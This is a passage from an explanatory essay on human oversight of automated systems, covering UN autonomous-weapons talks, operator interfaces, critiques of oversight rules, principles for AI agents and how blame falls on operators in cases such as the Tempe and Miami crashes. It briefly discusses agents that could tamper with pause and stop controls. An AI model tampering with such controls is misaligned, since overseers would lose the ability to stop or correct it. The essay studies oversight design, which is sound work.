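| ICRC | People must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself |
| Panama | Wanted to keep human control, partly to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime |
| Russia | Human control matters, but states should choose its form, and no new restrictions are needed |

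The Patriot crews' experience supports Singapore's objection. A rule that nobody can follow would either ban such defences or lead armies to ignore it. The ICRC's approach avoids this problem because a commander can control a weapon's effects in advance, by limiting where and for how long it operates and what it targets. But those limits can replace a person who could intervene only if they are compulsory. The ICRC insisted that they should be, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations.

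The experts adopted a non-binding report by consensus early on 5 September. The report kept "control and human judgment" as a requirement for complying with the law that applies in armed conflict. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons.

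By then 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. But the members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an agreement (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A group of government experts now has two years to draft the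 agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). In October 2026, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

### What an interface must supply

Whatever wording a treaty uses, a person needs suitable equipment to intervene in an attack. Puscas, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes three ways to control an autonomous weapon. People can limit the weapon itself, for instance to certain types of target, limit where it is used, or supervise it during use. The interface matters most for supervision, which is also the fallback when the other limits fail or unexpected events make the plan unworkable.

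For that fallback to work, the interface has to show the operator the weapon's status and behaviour and, if she is far away, its surroundings. It must also let her deactivate or override the weapon. Puscas adds that the interface must be usable, meaning that operators can achieve their aims with it, and that operators must have enough training. If the weapon keeps learning, they need further training, because their understanding of it can go out of date.

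The battery that shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003 did not meet these conditions. Its crew had controls, but the display misled them and they did not understand what their order would do. A person could have stopped the launch, so a legal adviser who checked only for that would have found no problem.

Displays that explain the AI's reasoning may help an operator notice such errors, but Puscas warns that they make the interaction more complex, which can weaken control. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires an interface that trained operators can understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. The experts' September report requires less explanation because it no longer mentions explainability, although its chair said it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

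### Can the law ask for what people cannot do?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks many rules on human oversight make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two criticisms. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They accept bad recommendations, override good ones, and seldom judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong.

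His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that an oversight rule can legitimise a system that should not have been bought. Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudsters. Critics object, so the office promises that an official will review every case. The promise makes the software acceptable, even though the official confirms nearly everything it flags. When an honest family loses its income, the office can say that a person made the decision, and the supplier can say that its software only gave advice.

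Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. Oversight by the recruiter with 36 seconds per applicant would probably fail such a test, though her software might satisfy Article 14.

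Other researchers accept much of this evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Designers and employers can influence all four. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), suggests assuming that overseers will make mistakes and having others check their work, as constitutions do with officials.

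Green's evidence also concerns people who assess an algorithm's advice, which is harder than some other kinds of oversight. The recruiter has to know which rankings are wrong, whereas a factory worker who sees a sleeve caught in a roller can press the stop button without judging how the machine reached a decision. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to Article 14's requirements on understanding and interpreting output than to its requirement for a stop control. Even so, he is right to ask for evidence. An organisation can use Sterz and colleagues' conditions to decide what to look for, but it still has to test whether its own reviewers catch errors.

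Under a more recent proposal, people would make fewer decisions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They accept that people cannot approve every action in a long series. Their tenth principle calls for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", which should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The principles appear in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

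Much like the AI Act, the principle divides the work between developers, who build the mechanisms that make agents pause, and deployers, who choose which kinds of oversight suit their situation. A separate principle on interruption requires that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with these controls. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

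Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible, but it tests only the agent. An agent might make few errors while its reviewer catches hardly any of them, as in Anthropic's experiment. To answer Green, a company would also have to measure the reviewer's catch rate at each intervention point. If that rate is close to zero, the company should redesign the checkpoint or stop presenting it as a safeguard. The principles are not legally binding, so for now companies can decide whether to do this.

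### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over what happened can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. They made a mistake, but the designers had given them a misleading display.

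The Tempe crash was a clearer test, because prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

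Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because she had more control than the person in it. She had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, and she probably would have had time to react if she had been watching. She also had good reason to know that looking away was dangerous. It is hard to argue that she deserved no blame.

The idea fits the distribution of blame much better. Vasquez could not change Uber's decisions about emergency braking, staffing and supervision, but she was the only person prosecutors charged. This is partly because, in criminal cases, prosecutors look for an individual whose conduct and state of mind they can prove. A television show streaming on her phone was easier to prove than the combined effect of many decisions within a company.

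Civil courts can divide responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. McGee settled with the victims' side before the case against Tesla came to trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do.

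In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

The jury assigned the larger share of the responsibility to McGee, who was pressing the accelerator, so the verdict does not show that manufacturers are always liable for their systems. But it still held Tesla partly responsible, treating the driver's inattention as something the company should have planned for. If the Arizona prosecutors had been able to divide the blame in the same way, Uber would probably have received a share too.

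Lawmakers can also prevent some of this misplaced blame. Under the UK Act, a user-in-charge who was reading while the car ran a red light would not be prosecuted for it unless she had ignored a request to take over. In Texas, a ticket for passing a school bus goes to Waymo, not to the remote assistant who wrongly answered "No".

These questions are harder to answer for weapons because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, as ThePrint reported from the talks in March 2026. Panama wants human control partly so that courts can identify who is responsible. That is a good reason to give commanders real control, but it could also tempt armies to name a responsible officer who has very little control.

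Users of AI agents face a similar risk. A permission prompt records that a particular person approved a particular command. If the command deletes a customer's data, the record will show that she approved it, but not that it was her two-hundredth approval that day or that the prompt gave her no way to see what the command would do. Bengio and colleagues say methods for attributing responsibility when agents fail are still nascent. To follow the Miami jury's example, a court would need evidence about how the developer designed the prompts and how often other users missed the same danger, and the developer holds most of that evidence.
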